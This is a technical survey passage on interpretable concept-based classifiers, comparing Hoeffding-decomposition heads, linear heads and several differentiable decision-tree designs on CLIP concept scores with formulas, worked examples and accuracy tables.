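With more classes, the program starts with the runner-up and fixes concepts until the predicted class is certain to stay ahead of it. It does the same for each remaining class, then tries to remove concepts one at a time. The result is a prime implicant, but not always the smallest one.

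On data sets with few classes, the prime implicant included on average about half of the concepts chosen for each class. For EuroSAT with ten concepts per class, the average was 4.7 for the Hoeffding model and 4.8 for the linear head, so the curves didn't make explanations shorter. On CUB with five concepts per class, the average was only 1.7, but that is about 340 curves over 200 species, so checking a full explanation can still be a lot of work.

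### A theorem about irrelevant concepts

Bénard and colleagues call a concept relevant to a class if it belongs to the smallest set of concepts that predicts the class as well as the whole list does. They prove that every function in the Hoeffding decomposition that involves an irrelevant concept is zero. This is because the class score depends only on the relevant concepts, so it has a decomposition that uses only those, and the decomposition is unique. In the simulated example, "short bill" gets a flat curve even though its score follows bill length closely.

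The theorem assumes that the scores are bounded and that every combination of them can occur. The second assumption is strong. EuroSAT's list of concepts includes both "lush and densely wooded areas" and "open and non-forested areas", and it is hard to imagine a picture with the top score for both. The assumption certainly fails when there are more concepts than the 768 numbers in CLIP's representation, because some scores are then weighted sums of others. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge this for two of their data sets, RESISC and ImageNet.

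The theorem also describes the true class probabilities, which are unknown. For a model fitted to data, a further result guarantees that a relevant concept ranks above the irrelevant ones only if the variance of its true effect is more than about 7.5 times that of an error term. The error term shrinks as the boosted trees become more accurate, but it contains unknown constants.

Relevance here means usefulness for prediction, so a concept stays in the model if its score leaks information about the class that no other concept provides. On EuroSAT, the Hoeffding model counted "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" in favour of "Forest", and Bénard and colleagues suspect that the blue-green colour of forests misleads CLIP.

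### Accuracy with the same number of concepts

This table gives the CLIP results in percent, with every class weighted equally. The headings "5" and "10" are the numbers of effective concepts.

| Data | Classes | Concepts in list | Linear, 5 | Hoeffding, 5 | Linear, 10 | Hoeffding, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 533 | 57.5 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| xView (vehicles, aircraft, boats) | 3 | 73 | 90.6 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 96.4 |
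| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 175 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 100 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| RESISC (overhead scenes) | 45 | 2,250 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 440 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| CUB | 200 | 723 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,751 | 41.2 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 66.9 |

With three concepts per class, the Hoeffding model was more accurate than the linear head on all eight data sets. With five concepts it was more accurate on six, and with ten on four, so the advantage of curves largely disappears as the number of concepts grows. Bénard and colleagues attribute the Hoeffding model's lower accuracy on CUB to the data set having only 30 training pictures per species, which favors a simpler model. When they replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, the Hoeffding model's accuracy on CUB with five concepts rose from 40.4 to 52.9 percent,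 compared with 43.8 percent for the linear head.

Some of the Hoeffding model's advantage at three and five concepts may come from the fitting procedure. The Hoeffding model refits its trees on the chosen concepts. A heavy penalty limits the linear head to a few concepts but also shrinks their weights, and the paper doesn't describe refitting the head without the penalty.

To test for leakage between concepts, Bénard and colleagues added a degraded copy of every concept, with scores capped at the 80th percentile and noise added. With five concepts per class, copies made up 35 to 78 percent of the concepts the linear head chose, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. For the Hoeffding model, the share was at most 4 percent except on CUB, where it was 24 percent.

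This test is unusually favorable to the argument because subtracting a copy from its original leaves, apart from noise, a score that is zero up to the 80th percentile and then rises. A linear head can use this difference to bend its straight line, much as it used "short bill" in the simulation. The test therefore confirms the mechanism, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary concept lists contain such a shortcut. In another version, with copies that were noisy squares of the original scores, the linear head selected fewer copies on four of the five data sets tested, and only 12 percent on Waterbirds.

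Replacing XGBoost and TreeHFD with an EBM helps separate the effect of using curves from the effect of the Hoeffding decomposition. With five concepts, the EBM was within about two points of the Hoeffding model on xView, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, and at most 3.2 percent of its choices were copies. On these data sets, curves gave most of the protection without the Hoeffding decomposition. On Waterbirds, the EBM was six points more accurate than the Hoeffding model, but 40 percent of its choices were copies. Its accuracy was only 17.2 percent on RESISC and 11.6 percent on CUB. Bénard and colleagues had cut training on those two data sets from 50,000 rounds to 1,000 because they estimated that a full run on RESISC would take 200 hours, compared with ten minutes for their own model. The low scores therefore reflect the EBM's long training time more than its curves.

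They also deleted suspicious concepts from trained heads. On CIFAR-10, they judged 13 of the linear head's positive concepts and five of the Hoeffding model's clearly irrelevant. Deleting these lowered accuracy from 96.4 to 85.1 percent for the linear head and from 96.2 to 95.1 percent for the Hoeffding model. In another test, most training pictures of beds also showed cats, while the test pictures of beds showed dogs instead of cats. Deleting the concept "cat" reduced accuracy on beds from 78 percent to zero for the linear head and from 87 to 82 percent for the Hoeffding model.

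The Hoeffding model held up less well on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When Bénard and colleagues deleted the background concepts without retraining, the model's accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 89.3 to 36.1 percent. They call these deletions interventions, but none of them corrects the value of a concept in a single picture. It isn't clear what the correct value would be, since even a picture that plainly shows a harbour has no true cosine similarity with the word "harbor".

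### Explaining an object detector

xView is a collection of overhead images in which some cars are only a few pixels wide. A separate network, the detector, finds the objects and gives each one a score for vehicle, aircraft and boat. The Hoeffding model learns to reproduce these scores from 73 concepts. Some describe shapes, such as "white cross-shaped object", and CLIP scores them on a tight crop around the object. Others describe the surroundings, such as a taxiway or a marina, and CLIP scores them on a crop ten times as wide and high.

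With five concepts per class, the Hoeffding model matched the detector's classification 90 percent of the time, and the linear head 67 percent. The Hoeffding model explained between 65 and 76 percent of the variance in the detector's scores, and the linear head between 40 and 52 percent. With ten concepts, the Hoeffding model matched the classification 93 percent of the time and the linear head 88 percent. These gaps are larger than when the heads are trained on the classes directly, which Bénard and colleagues attribute to the curves being more flexible in fitting continuous scores.

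In this setup, the detector never uses the concepts, so they are not a bottleneck for it. The curves describe a model that imitates the detector, much as in LIME, and this model can rely on different evidence. For one car, the largest contributions came from the surrounding road and from "white blurry shape on darker background". A person can check both in the picture, but this doesn't show whether the detector used the road. The method also doesn't explain how the detector located the object.

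### What the fixed encoder costs

TreeHFD's curves, like the EBM's, consist of flat steps, so no gradient reaches the concept encoder, and CLIP's scores stay fixed even if they fit the task badly. Smoothing the steps would not help much, because most curves are flat at both ends and would still pass back almost no gradient there.

On CUB, the choice of encoder made a much larger difference than the choice between a line and a curve. The 723 concepts came from Srivastava and colleagues, who trained a concept layer on labels from an object detector and put a linear head on top. At five effective concepts, they reached 60.4 percent with a smaller version of CLIP. On CLIP's untrained scores, the linear head reached 44.1 percent and the Hoeffding model 40.4. Part of the difference between encoders may be leakage, because the object detector looked only for concepts listed for the species in each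 picture, and De Santis and colleagues point out that such labels carry information about the class.

Srivastava and colleagues trained their concept layer before the head, so this improvement did not need a gradient through the head. Boosted trees could use the same trained scores, but Bénard and colleagues did not try this.

Because CLIP is fixed, training the head cannot make it encode extra information about the class in a concept's score, as joint training can. Both heads also receive the same scores, which makes the comparison between them cleaner. But the scores can still leak, as they did with the frozen digit encoder of Mahinpei and colleagues. Measuring that leakage requires true concept labels, which mixed concept bottleneck models use to look for it in a tree's splits.

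## The deep neural decision tree and its exponential number of leaves

The Hoeffding model starts from trees that combine concepts but keeps only the curves, so it cannot express rule B, which accepts a bird with either a crest or an eye ring but not both. A single decision tree can express this rule by testing for a crest and then, in both branches, for an eye ring. Each of the four combinations has its own leaf, and the two leaves for birds with exactly one feature predict yes. To follow a prediction, a person reads only the tests on one path.

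### How an ordinary tree grows

The standard method, CART, dates from 1984 and builds a tree from the top down. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, works through the procedure on a small example. At each step, the program tries every feature and every possible cut, and measures how mixed the classes would be in the two resulting groups. The usual measure is the Gini impurity,

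1 − Σ p_c²,

where p_c is the share of class c in the group. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The program picks the cut that gives the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size. It then repeats the search inside each group until the groups are pure or some other stopping rule applies.

This search looks only one question ahead, which makes rule B hard to learn. Suppose that crest and eye ring each occur in half of all birds, independently of each other. Half of the birds then belong to the species, so the impurity is 0.5. A split on crest leaves it at 0.5, because half of the crested birds and half of the uncrested birds belong to the species. The same is true of a split on eye ring. Splitting on both, one after the other, separates the birds perfectly, but a third concept that happens to be slightly more common in the species than in other birds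 would look like a better first question.

Marton's example shows the same problem in a milder form. Of 20 passengers on the Titanic, seven survived, which gives an impurity of 0.455. Splitting between high and low fares hardly changes this, while splitting at age 18.5 lowers it to 0.375. CART therefore starts with age, and its finished tree classifies 17 of the 20 passengers correctly. The best possible tree starts with the fare and classifies all 20 correctly, using five questions instead of four.

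Gradient descent could adjust all the questions together, but the output of a hard cut on the crest score is constant on either side of the cut, so no gradient passes back to the encoder. The cut gets no gradient either, because moving it from 0.5 to 0.51 changes nothing if no bird's score lies in between. The choice of concept for each question is also discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust it.

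### Soft bins

Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales (2018), in *Deep Neural Decision Trees*, replace the hard cut with soft binning, a differentiable assignment of a number to intervals. With n cut points β₁ < β₂ < … < βₙ, an input x gets n + 1 weights, one for each interval:

π = softmax((wx + b) / τ),

w = [1, 2, …, n + 1],

b = [0, −β₁, −β₁ − β₂, …, −β₁ − β₂ − … − βₙ].

The softmax function raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The vector w is fixed, and training changes only the cut points. The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights are concentrated on one interval.

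The formula works because neighbouring entries of wx + b differ by x minus the cut between them. The second entry is larger than the first when x is above β₁, the third is larger than the second when x is above β₂, and so on. The largest entry therefore always belongs to the interval that contains x. With cuts at 0.33 and 0.66, an input of 0.5 gives the entries 0.5, 0.67 and 0.51. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.31, 0.37 and 0.32, so the middle interval has only slightly more weight than the others. At 0.1 the weights are 0.13, 0.72 and 0.15, and at 0.01 the middle interval has almost all the weight.

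For a yes-or-no concept, one cut at 0.5 is enough. The two entries are then x and 2x − 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, an input of 1 gives the weights (0.0067, 0.9933), and an input of 0 gives the same weights in reverse order.

### One leaf for every combination

To build the tree, Yang and colleagues bin every feature separately and take the Kronecker product of the results:

z = π₁ ⊗ π₂ ⊗ … ⊗ π_D.

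This product multiplies every weight for the first feature by every weight for the second, then multiplies each result by every weight for the third, and so on. The vector z has one entry for each combination of intervals, and so one for each leaf, and its entries add up to 1. A linear classifier at the leaves then produces the answer. In its simplest form, each leaf has a learned score for each class, and the model averages these scores using the entries of z as weights.

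For a bird with a crest but no eye ring, the calculation for rule B is as follows:

| Leaf | Crest weight × eye-ring weight | Leaf weight | Leaf score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crest, no eye ring | 0.0067 × 0.9933 | 0.0066 | −1 |
| No crest, eye ring | 0.0067 × 0.0067 | 0.00004 | +1 |
| Crest, no eye ring | 0.9933 × 0.9933 | 0.987 | +1 |
| Crest, eye ring | 0.9933 × 0.0067 | 0.0066 | −1 |

The right leaf has 98.7 percent of the weight, and the bird's score is 0.97. A bird with only an eye ring also scores 0.97, and the other two kinds of bird score −0.97. So the tree can express this combination, which an additive model with a single score cannot.

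It can also express rule A, which accepts bills between 0.4 and 0.6, with two cuts and the leaf scores −1, +1 and −1. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft edges narrow the accepted range to about 0.42 to 0.58, but at 0.01 the range is almost exact.

Gradient descent trains all the cut points and leaf scores at once, and the whole model takes about 20 lines of code. But the tree tests every concept on every path, with the same cuts in every branch, so it never learns which concept to test, and the order of the tests makes no difference. It is more like a table with one cell for every combination of test outcomes than a tree grown by CART. With hard concepts, any cut between 0 and 1 separates the two values, so training only learns the leaf scores.

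### The price of a sharp cut

With one cut, the slope of a bin weight p has magnitude p(1 − p)/τ. This slope determines how much of the gradient reaches the concept encoder. The table shows how the slope depends on the temperature for a cut at 0.5 and the bird with a crest but no eye ring.

| Temperature | Weight on the right leaf | Slope at a score of 0.5 | Slope at a score of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
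| 1 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 25 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Suppose the encoder gives a crested bird a crest score of 0. Joint training most needs to correct mistakes like this, but at a temperature of 0.1 the slope there is almost 40 times smaller than at the cut, and at 0.01 there is no usable gradient. A temperature of 1 solves this problem but spreads every bird over all four leaves, so following one path would no longer explain a prediction.

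The gradient for one concept also depends on the others. If p and q are the weights that the crest and the eye ring put on "present", the score for rule B is −(2p − 1)(2q − 1). When the eye-ring score is 0.5, q is also 0.5 and the gradient for the crest is zero. The rule causes this, not the tree, because under rule B a crest is no evidence either way until the eye ring is known.

Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to get a sharper tree. One is to lower the temperature gradually, so that gradients are useful early in training and the cuts are sharp at the end. The other is to use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which draws a single interval at random for the prediction and uses soft weights only to compute the gradient.

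A low temperature helps concept models in one way, by removing most of the fine detail in a soft score. In Havasi and colleagues' example, a head could tell cats from dogs by checking whether the fur score was slightly above the tail score. A tree with one sharp cut per concept puts scores of 0.93 and 0.91 in the same interval and loses that difference, unless training places a cut between them.

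### Five million billion billion billion leaves

With one cut per concept, K concepts give 2^K leaves. That is four leaves for crest and eye ring and 1,024 for the ten concepts in the knee x-rays. But the knee concepts are graded, and separating four grades takes three cuts. With three cuts for each of the ten concepts, the tree would have 4¹⁰ leaves, or about a million. For the 112 bird concepts, one cut each gives 2¹¹² leaves, or about 5 × 10³³. Every leaf needs a score for each of 200 species, so no computer could store this head.

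Yang and colleagues propose two remedies and prefer storing only the leaves that some training case reaches, since the number of these grows much more slowly than the total. This would save a lot of storage on the bird data, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so the true concepts can reach at most 200 leaves.

The paths would still be hard to read. Each leaf stands for a list of 112 answers, while an ordinary tree with balanced splits can separate 200 species with about eight questions per path. The head would also be sensitive to concept errors, because a single wrong concept sends a bird to another leaf, most likely an empty one. In the hard-concept model of Havasi and colleagues, all 112 concepts were right in only 68 percent of photographs, so about a third of the birds would miss the leaf for their species. A linear head that counts matching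 concepts would still classify many of them correctly.

The other remedy is to train several trees on random subsets of the features. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues did this for tables with more than 12 features. They trained ten trees on ten features each and combined their predictions by voting. They acknowledge that this makes the model less interpretable. The ten trees have 10,240 leaves in total, and to follow one prediction a person has to read ten paths of ten questions and count the votes.

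Random subsets also undermine the reason for using a tree. Ten random draws of ten concepts from 112 would cover only about 68 different concepts on average. Rule B requires at least one tree that includes both crest and eye ring. Otherwise, each vote depends on at most one of the two, so the vote count is an additive model of them and cannot express the rule. The chance that at least one of the ten trees includes both is only 7 percent, and the other nine could still outvote that tree.

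### The experiments of 2018

Yang and colleagues tested the model on 14 tables of ordinary features, such as flight delays, credit records and measurements of iris flowers. They compared it with a single tree from a standard CART program and with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 50 units. Their own model had one cut per feature. Averaging their test accuracies gives these figures, in percent:

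| Data | Deep neural decision tree | CART | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tables with up to 11 features (one tree) | 82.7 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| Four tables with 19 to 54 features (ten trees voting) | 64.3 | 83.6 | 60.8 |

The deep neural decision tree was about as accurate as CART on tables with few features but far less accurate on tables with many. The random feature subsets therefore seem to have reduced accuracy as well as readability. On Covertype, which has 54 features, ten neural trees voting together reached 49.0 percent accuracy, while a single CART tree reached 93.9 percent.

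The neural network is a weak point of comparison. It had exactly the same accuracy as the deep neural decision tree on five datasets. On one of these, Iris, all three models were perfect. On the other four, which include poker hands at 50.0 percent and Covertype at 49.0 percent, the accuracies most likely matched because both models always predicted the most common class. Yang and colleagues call the comparison only indicative because they could have tuned all three models further.

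"Deep Neural Decision Trees" also examines which cut points the model uses, counting a cut as active if at least one case in the data falls on each side of it. As the number of cuts per feature rose from one to five on four small tabular datasets, the share of active cuts generally fell, while accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. The paper concludes that the model partly regulates its own complexity, because extra cuts move outside the range of the data instead of fitting noise.

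When all the cuts for a feature are inactive, the feature no longer affects the prediction. Over ten training runs on the iris data, one of the four measurements was inactive every time and another in nine runs. On Haberman's data about survival after surgery, two of the three features were always inactive, including the one that CART ranked as most important. This would be useful for dropping concepts from a concept head, since each inactive concept with one cut halves the number of leaves that matter.

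But the finding may have a less favourable explanation. A cut far outside the data gets almost no gradient, so training can hardly move it back. At a temperature of 0.1, a cut at 2 on a concept that runs from 0 to 1 gets a slope of at most 0.0005. The tree and the neural network also had the same accuracy on Haberman's data, 70.9 percent, which may mean that both always predicted the same class, and a model that does so doesn't need any features. Yang and colleagues left the cause for future work. They also left open whether the tree could be trained together with an image network, so the paper has no evidence about the gradient that reaches a concept encoder.

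### Trees that learn which concept to ask about

The main method in Marton's thesis, GradTree, avoids the full table of combinations. It learns a tree of fixed depth d, with 2^d − 1 questions and 2^d leaves, however many concepts there are. Each question has a selection weight and a cut for every concept, and uses only the concept with the highest selection weight. Because each concept has its own cut, a question that switches from crest to bill length during training doesn't have to reuse the cut for crest. For the birds, a tree of depth 8 would have 256 leaves and about 108,000 numbers to learn.

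GradTree makes its predictions with hard choices and hard cuts. To compute gradients, it uses the slopes of smooth functions instead, a technique called the straight-through operator. For the cut, it uses the slope of a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a cut at 0.5 and concept scores between 0 and 1, that slope is always between 0.23 and 0.25, so a crest wrongly scored as 0 would get almost as strong a correction as one scored as 0.5. But this is the gradient of a different function from the one that makes the predictions. Also, only the concepts on a bird's path through the tree receive a gradient from the answer.

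Marton compared GradTree with CART, the deep neural decision tree (2018) and two other methods on 36 tabular datasets. He ran the deep neural decision tree only on the 16 datasets with at most 12 features. The table below shows the average of his macro F1 scores over those 16. Macro F1 balances false alarms against missed cases and counts every class equally (higher is better). The tree sizes are his own averages over all the datasets that each method could handle.

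| | GradTree | Deep neural decision tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, nine tables with two classes | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.777 |
| F1, seven tables with more classes | 0.587 | 0.522 | 0.587 |
| Tree size, two classes | 54 | 887 | 67 |
| Tree size, more classes | 86 | 907 | 76 |

GradTree scored higher than the 2018 model on 12 of the 16 tables, and so did CART. The comparison may be a little unfair to the 2018 model, because Marton made its splits hard at prediction time and allowed it only one cut per feature, although Yang and colleagues had found that a few more cuts improve accuracy. The 2018 model did have the smallest gap between training and test scores on two-class tables, at 0.039, compared with 0.051 for GradTree and 0.183 for CART.

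The difference in size is harder to dismiss, because the 2018 model's trees were more than ten times as large even though it ran only on the narrower tables. Marton notes that they are also difficult to prune. Both branches share the same cut in the Kronecker construction, so someone can't delete the question about the eye ring for uncrested birds and keep it for crested ones, as they could in an ordinary tree.

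In his thesis, Marton also tested the two ways to sharpen a tree that Yang and colleagues had suggested, but he applied them to GradTree. With tuned settings, GradTree's average F1 score was 0.771 on two-class tables and 0.699 on those with more classes. The Gumbel version of the straight-through operator reduced these scores to 0.569 and 0.297, which Marton attributes to the random choices disrupting training. Gradually lowering the temperature gave 0.759 and 0.601.

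The most worrying result for bird species is that CART had the best score on six of the seven multi-class tables with more than 12 features. Marton attributes this to a harder training problem, since every additional feature adds parameters to each question and every additional class adds parameters to each leaf. The bird task, with 112 concepts as features and 200 classes, is demanding in both respects.

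### Questions about weighted sums

Other gradient-trained trees use oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold. Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024), in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, show that such a tree can be trained as a classifier without soft splits or substitute gradients. They rewrite the hard tree as a network of ReLU units, called DTSemNet, that always gives the same answer as the tree.

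For each question i, the network computes v_i, the weighted sum minus the cut. One ReLU unit outputs v_i if it is positive, and another outputs −v_i if that is positive, so exactly one of the two is active. Each leaf adds up the outputs of all these units except those that contradict an answer on its path. The leaf that the bird reaches omits only units that output zero, while every other leaf omits at least one active unit and so has a lower total.

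In the tree for rule B, the first question has v = crest − 0.5, and both questions on the second level have v = eye ring − 0.5. For a bird with a crest and no eye ring, the three values are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the active units add up to 1.5. The leaf totals are:

- 1.5 for crest and no eye ring, which is the right leaf.
- 1.0 for neither feature, because this leaf leaves out the unit for "crest".
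- 1.0 for both features, because this leaf leaves out a unit for "no eye ring".
- 0.5 for an eye ring without a crest, because this leaf leaves out one unit of each kind.

Each class's score is the highest total among its leaves, so "yes" wins by 1.5 to 1.0. These totals change in proportion to the concept scores and don't level off at 0 or 1, which avoids the vanishing slopes of soft bins. But the margin between the classes depends only on the concept closer to its cut. If the crest score is 0.9 and the eye-ring score is 0.2, the margin is 0.3, and a small change in the crest score doesn't affect it.

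DTSemNet had the best or joint best accuracy on all 14 small tables and the best or joint best on all eight larger data sets. On letter recognition, which has 26 classes, it reached 89.2 percent, compared with 86.1 for a similar tree trained with substitute gradients and 70.1 for CART. Panda and colleagues did not test the deep neural decision tree, but Yang and colleagues had tested it in 2018 on two of the same small tables. It reached 94.9 percent on breast cancer and 95.1 on car evaluation, compared with 97.2 and 93.3 for DTSemNet. The test cases were probably different, so neither model is clearly ahead on small tables.

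Oblique trees improve on CART but are considerably harder to read. With bird concepts, each question in an oblique tree would be a separate linear head, so a person following a path of eight questions would have to check 896 products of a weight and a concept, compared with 112 for one species' score in a linear head. An oblique question can also compare the fur score with the tail score directly, which is the kind of leakage that a sharp cut on single concepts makes difficult.

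### Questions that branch on a curve

*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) makes the questions more flexible while keeping each one about a single feature. In its Shape Generalized Tree, each question applies a shape function to one feature and sends the case left if the result is zero or less, and right otherwise. Rule A takes two questions in an ordinary tree, one for each end of the range. In a Shape Generalized Tree it takes one, with a curve that is positive between 0.4 and 0.6. Upadhya and Cohen prove that there is no upper limit on how many questions this can save, because a curve can cross zero any number of times.

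The method builds the tree from the top down, as CART does. For each feature, a small tree first divides its range into intervals. The method then assigns each interval to the left or right branch to make the resulting groups as pure as possible, and picks the feature that gives the purest groups. A version with three branches per node works the same way.

On 26 data sets of ordinary features, CART had an average test accuracy of 85.2 percent, the two-way shape tree 86.3 percent and the three-way shape tree 87.8 percent, each with its best settings up to a depth of six. Revising the questions in the finished shape trees, with a method that also prunes them, raised their averages to 86.8 and 88.0 percent. Upadhya and Cohen did not compare these trees with the deep neural decision tree.

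They argue that their trees are easier to read than additive models in one respect, because explaining a single prediction takes only the curves on one path of a tree but every curve in an additive model. In a tree that predicts from eye movements whether a text is relevant to the reader, one explanation has three conditions, the last of which is that the title has four or five words. They concede that a curve can take more effort to read than a simple cut, and they have not tested the trees on people.

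As in an additive head, these curves add nothing for hard concepts, because an ordinary cut already separates 0 from 1. With soft scores, a question that separates crest scores between 0.6 and 0.8 from all others may depend on leaked information rather than on whether a crest is present.

Another version lets a question use a curve over two features, so rule B would fit in a single question. On the 23 data sets where the comparison was possible, this version averaged 91.4 percent, compared with 89.6 for trees whose questions use weighted sums of two features. But the program still chooses its questions one at a time, and its curves all consist of flat steps. Like CART, it can only be fitted to concept scores from an encoder that has already been trained.

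## Differentiable trees trained with an image network

The name "neural decision tree" also covers a different family of models, in which each node sends an input both left and right with learned probabilities. Such a tree has a fixed depth and a separate test at each node, unlike the table of combinations that Yang and colleagues build. The probabilities change smoothly with the inputs, so a gradient can pass through the whole tree into an image network.

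### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, give each node i a weight for every input and compute the probability of going right as

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i · x + b_i)).

Here w_i · x is a weighted sum of all the inputs, b_i is a constant, and β sets how sharp the decision is. The logistic function σ turns the result into p_i(x), the probability of going right, so the probability of going left is 1 − p_i(x). The path probability P^ℓ(x) of a leaf ℓ is the product of the probabilities along the branches that lead to it. Each leaf holds a distribution Q^ℓ over the classes, which is the same for every input.

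Rule B, which accepts a bird with a crest or an eye ring but not both, takes three nodes: one that uses only the crest and two below it that use only the eye ring. With cuts at 0.5 and β = 10, the branch probabilities are the same as those of soft bins at a temperature of 0.1. With many concepts, however, the soft tree can be much smaller. For the 112 bird concepts, a soft tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves and about 80,000 parameters to learn, while the soft-bin design has 2¹¹² leaves.

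Training minimises the loss of each leaf, weighted by its path probability:

L(x) = Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) × [−Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ],

where T_k is the target probability of class k. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra logarithm, which would apply to a negative number, but the description in words gives this loss.) Suppose a bird reaches two leaves with probability 0.5 each, and one gives the right species a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which would cost −log 0.5 = 0.69. The loss above is 1.20, so it penalises spreading a bird over leaves that disagree, and it favours trees in which one leaf is enough for a prediction.

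Frosst and Hinton found that nodes tended to get stuck sending nearly all inputs to one side, because the slope of σ is close to zero there. They added a penalty that pushes each node towards an even split and halves in strength with each level down the tree. In a tree that takes concepts as inputs, this penalty would discourage nodes near the top from splitting on rare features, even those that identify a species perfectly.

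The finished tree can predict from the leaf with the highest path probability or from the average of all leaves. Averaging was "marginally better" in accuracy, but explaining the average involves all 255 nodes of a depth-8 tree instead of the eight on one path. Frosst and Hinton therefore report results for the single leaf. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45 percent accuracy, compared with 99.21 percent for a convolutional network. Training the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76 percent. The network only supplied targets, and the tree took pixels as input, so no gradient passed from the tree into another network.

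### Questions that weigh every input

When a tree classifies images of digits, a person can view a node's weights as a picture. One node low in the MNIST tree separates 3s from 8s, and its weights show the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Weights on concepts don't form a picture, so a person has to work out what the weighted sum of concepts means.

Birds that pass the question "crest > 0.5" all have a crest, as far as the encoder can tell. A bird can pass the weighted question "2 × crest + eye ring + wing bar > 1.5" with only a crest, or with an eye ring and a wing bar but no crest. It can also pass when none of the three features is clearly present, because soft scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 give a weighted sum of 1.6. No short name describes this mixed group, and every later question on the path applies only to it. With 112 concepts, there are far more ways to pass.

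As a compromise, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a tree on top of an image network and limit each node to a weighted sum of a few features. However, the network learns these features itself, so they have no names in advance.

### Trees over classes, named afterwards

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) replace the last linear layer of an image classifier with a tree that has one leaf per class. To build the tree, they take each class's weights from the last layer of a trained network and repeatedly merge the classes or groups with the most similar weights. A node's weights are the average of the weights of all classes below it, so each node compares average class scores.

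Suppose the network scores a picture 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 2 for ship and 1 for truck. The animals average 3.5 and the vehicles 1.5, so the top node gives the animals a probability of σ(3.5 − 1.5) = 0.88. The next node gives cat a probability of σ(4 − 3) = 0.73, so the path probability of cat is 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64. The model predicts the class with the highest path probability.

The network then needs more training, with a loss on the path probability of the correct class, and the gradient of this loss reaches the whole image network. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 network, the tree reached 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 75.9 for the original classifier and 61.9 for a tree without the extra loss. On ImageNet, with a stronger network, the tree reached 76.6 percent, compared with 77.2 for the original classifier.

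This model has no named concepts. After building the tree, Wan and colleagues label its nodes with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind. If dog and cat share a parent node, its label is "mammal", the narrowest category that contains both. The label is based on the classes below a node, not on what the node responds to. In one tree, the network classified 88 percent of pictures of seashores, a class absent from training, as a "vehicle with blue context", presumably because of the water. A weaker network produced a tree that grouped frog, cat and airplane together.

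Wan and colleagues recognise this problem and treat a label as a hypothesis, which they test on classes the network has never seen. For example, an elephant should take the animal branch at a node labelled "animal or vehicle". In a ResNet-18 tree, that node sent 74.8 percent of unseen pictures the right way, and the "carnivore or ungulate" node sent 67.8 percent. The original network did worse on the same pictures, at 66.1 and 51.4 percent. But a label that fails for a quarter to a third of new pictures is a poor guide to what the node does. A person also can't intervene by correcting a concept, because the nodes don't represent concepts.

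The paper's evidence that people can use these explanations is weaker than it looks. Participants saw explanations for three pictures and had to find the one the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's decisions and in 87 of 600 with heat maps of the important pixels. Wan and colleagues call the tree's result nearly three times better, but guessing would have given about 200 correct responses. In another survey, which used heavily blurred pictures, 52 percent of responses agreed with the tree, although it was right for only 30 percent of the pictures.

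### Concept Flow Models

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) keeps the tree over classes but bases the decision at each node on named concepts. As in the Hoeffding model, the concept scores come from CLIP.

A clustering algorithm builds the hierarchy from the average of CLIP's representations of the training pictures in each class. At every step, it merges the two groups whose union adds the least spread within groups. Nodes that separate very similar groups are then pruned, which leaves fewer nodes with more branches. The language model GPT-4.1 names the resulting groups from their lists of classes.

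Here too, the concepts come from a language model, which proposes visual descriptions for each class. Each node collects the proposals for all classes below it and drops any that contain a class name or nearly repeat another concept. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts classes from the scores of the remaining concepts, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and keeps the concepts with the largest total weights. The number it keeps depends partly on an equal share of the overall concept budget and partly on the node's number of branches.

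For branch j of node v, the score is

s_vj = (w_1j c₁ + w_2j c₂ + … + w_rj c_r) / T_v,

where c₁ to c_r are the node's own concepts and T_v is a learned temperature. A softmax over the branches turns these scores into probabilities, so each node is a small linear head. The model multiplies the probabilities along the path to a class, then multiplies the result by a learned calibration factor for that class. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product for the right class.

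Training changes only the weights, temperatures and calibration factors, although Wang and Paschke describe it as end-to-end. CLIP stays frozen, and the hierarchy and concept lists are fixed before training begins. Gradients could pass through the formula into an encoder, but these experiments don't train one.

The design partly answers the objection to neural-backed trees, because the node weighs concepts such as "whisker pads", which a person can look for in the picture. However, a group name such as "Domesticated" is still added after the clustering and plays no part in the computation.

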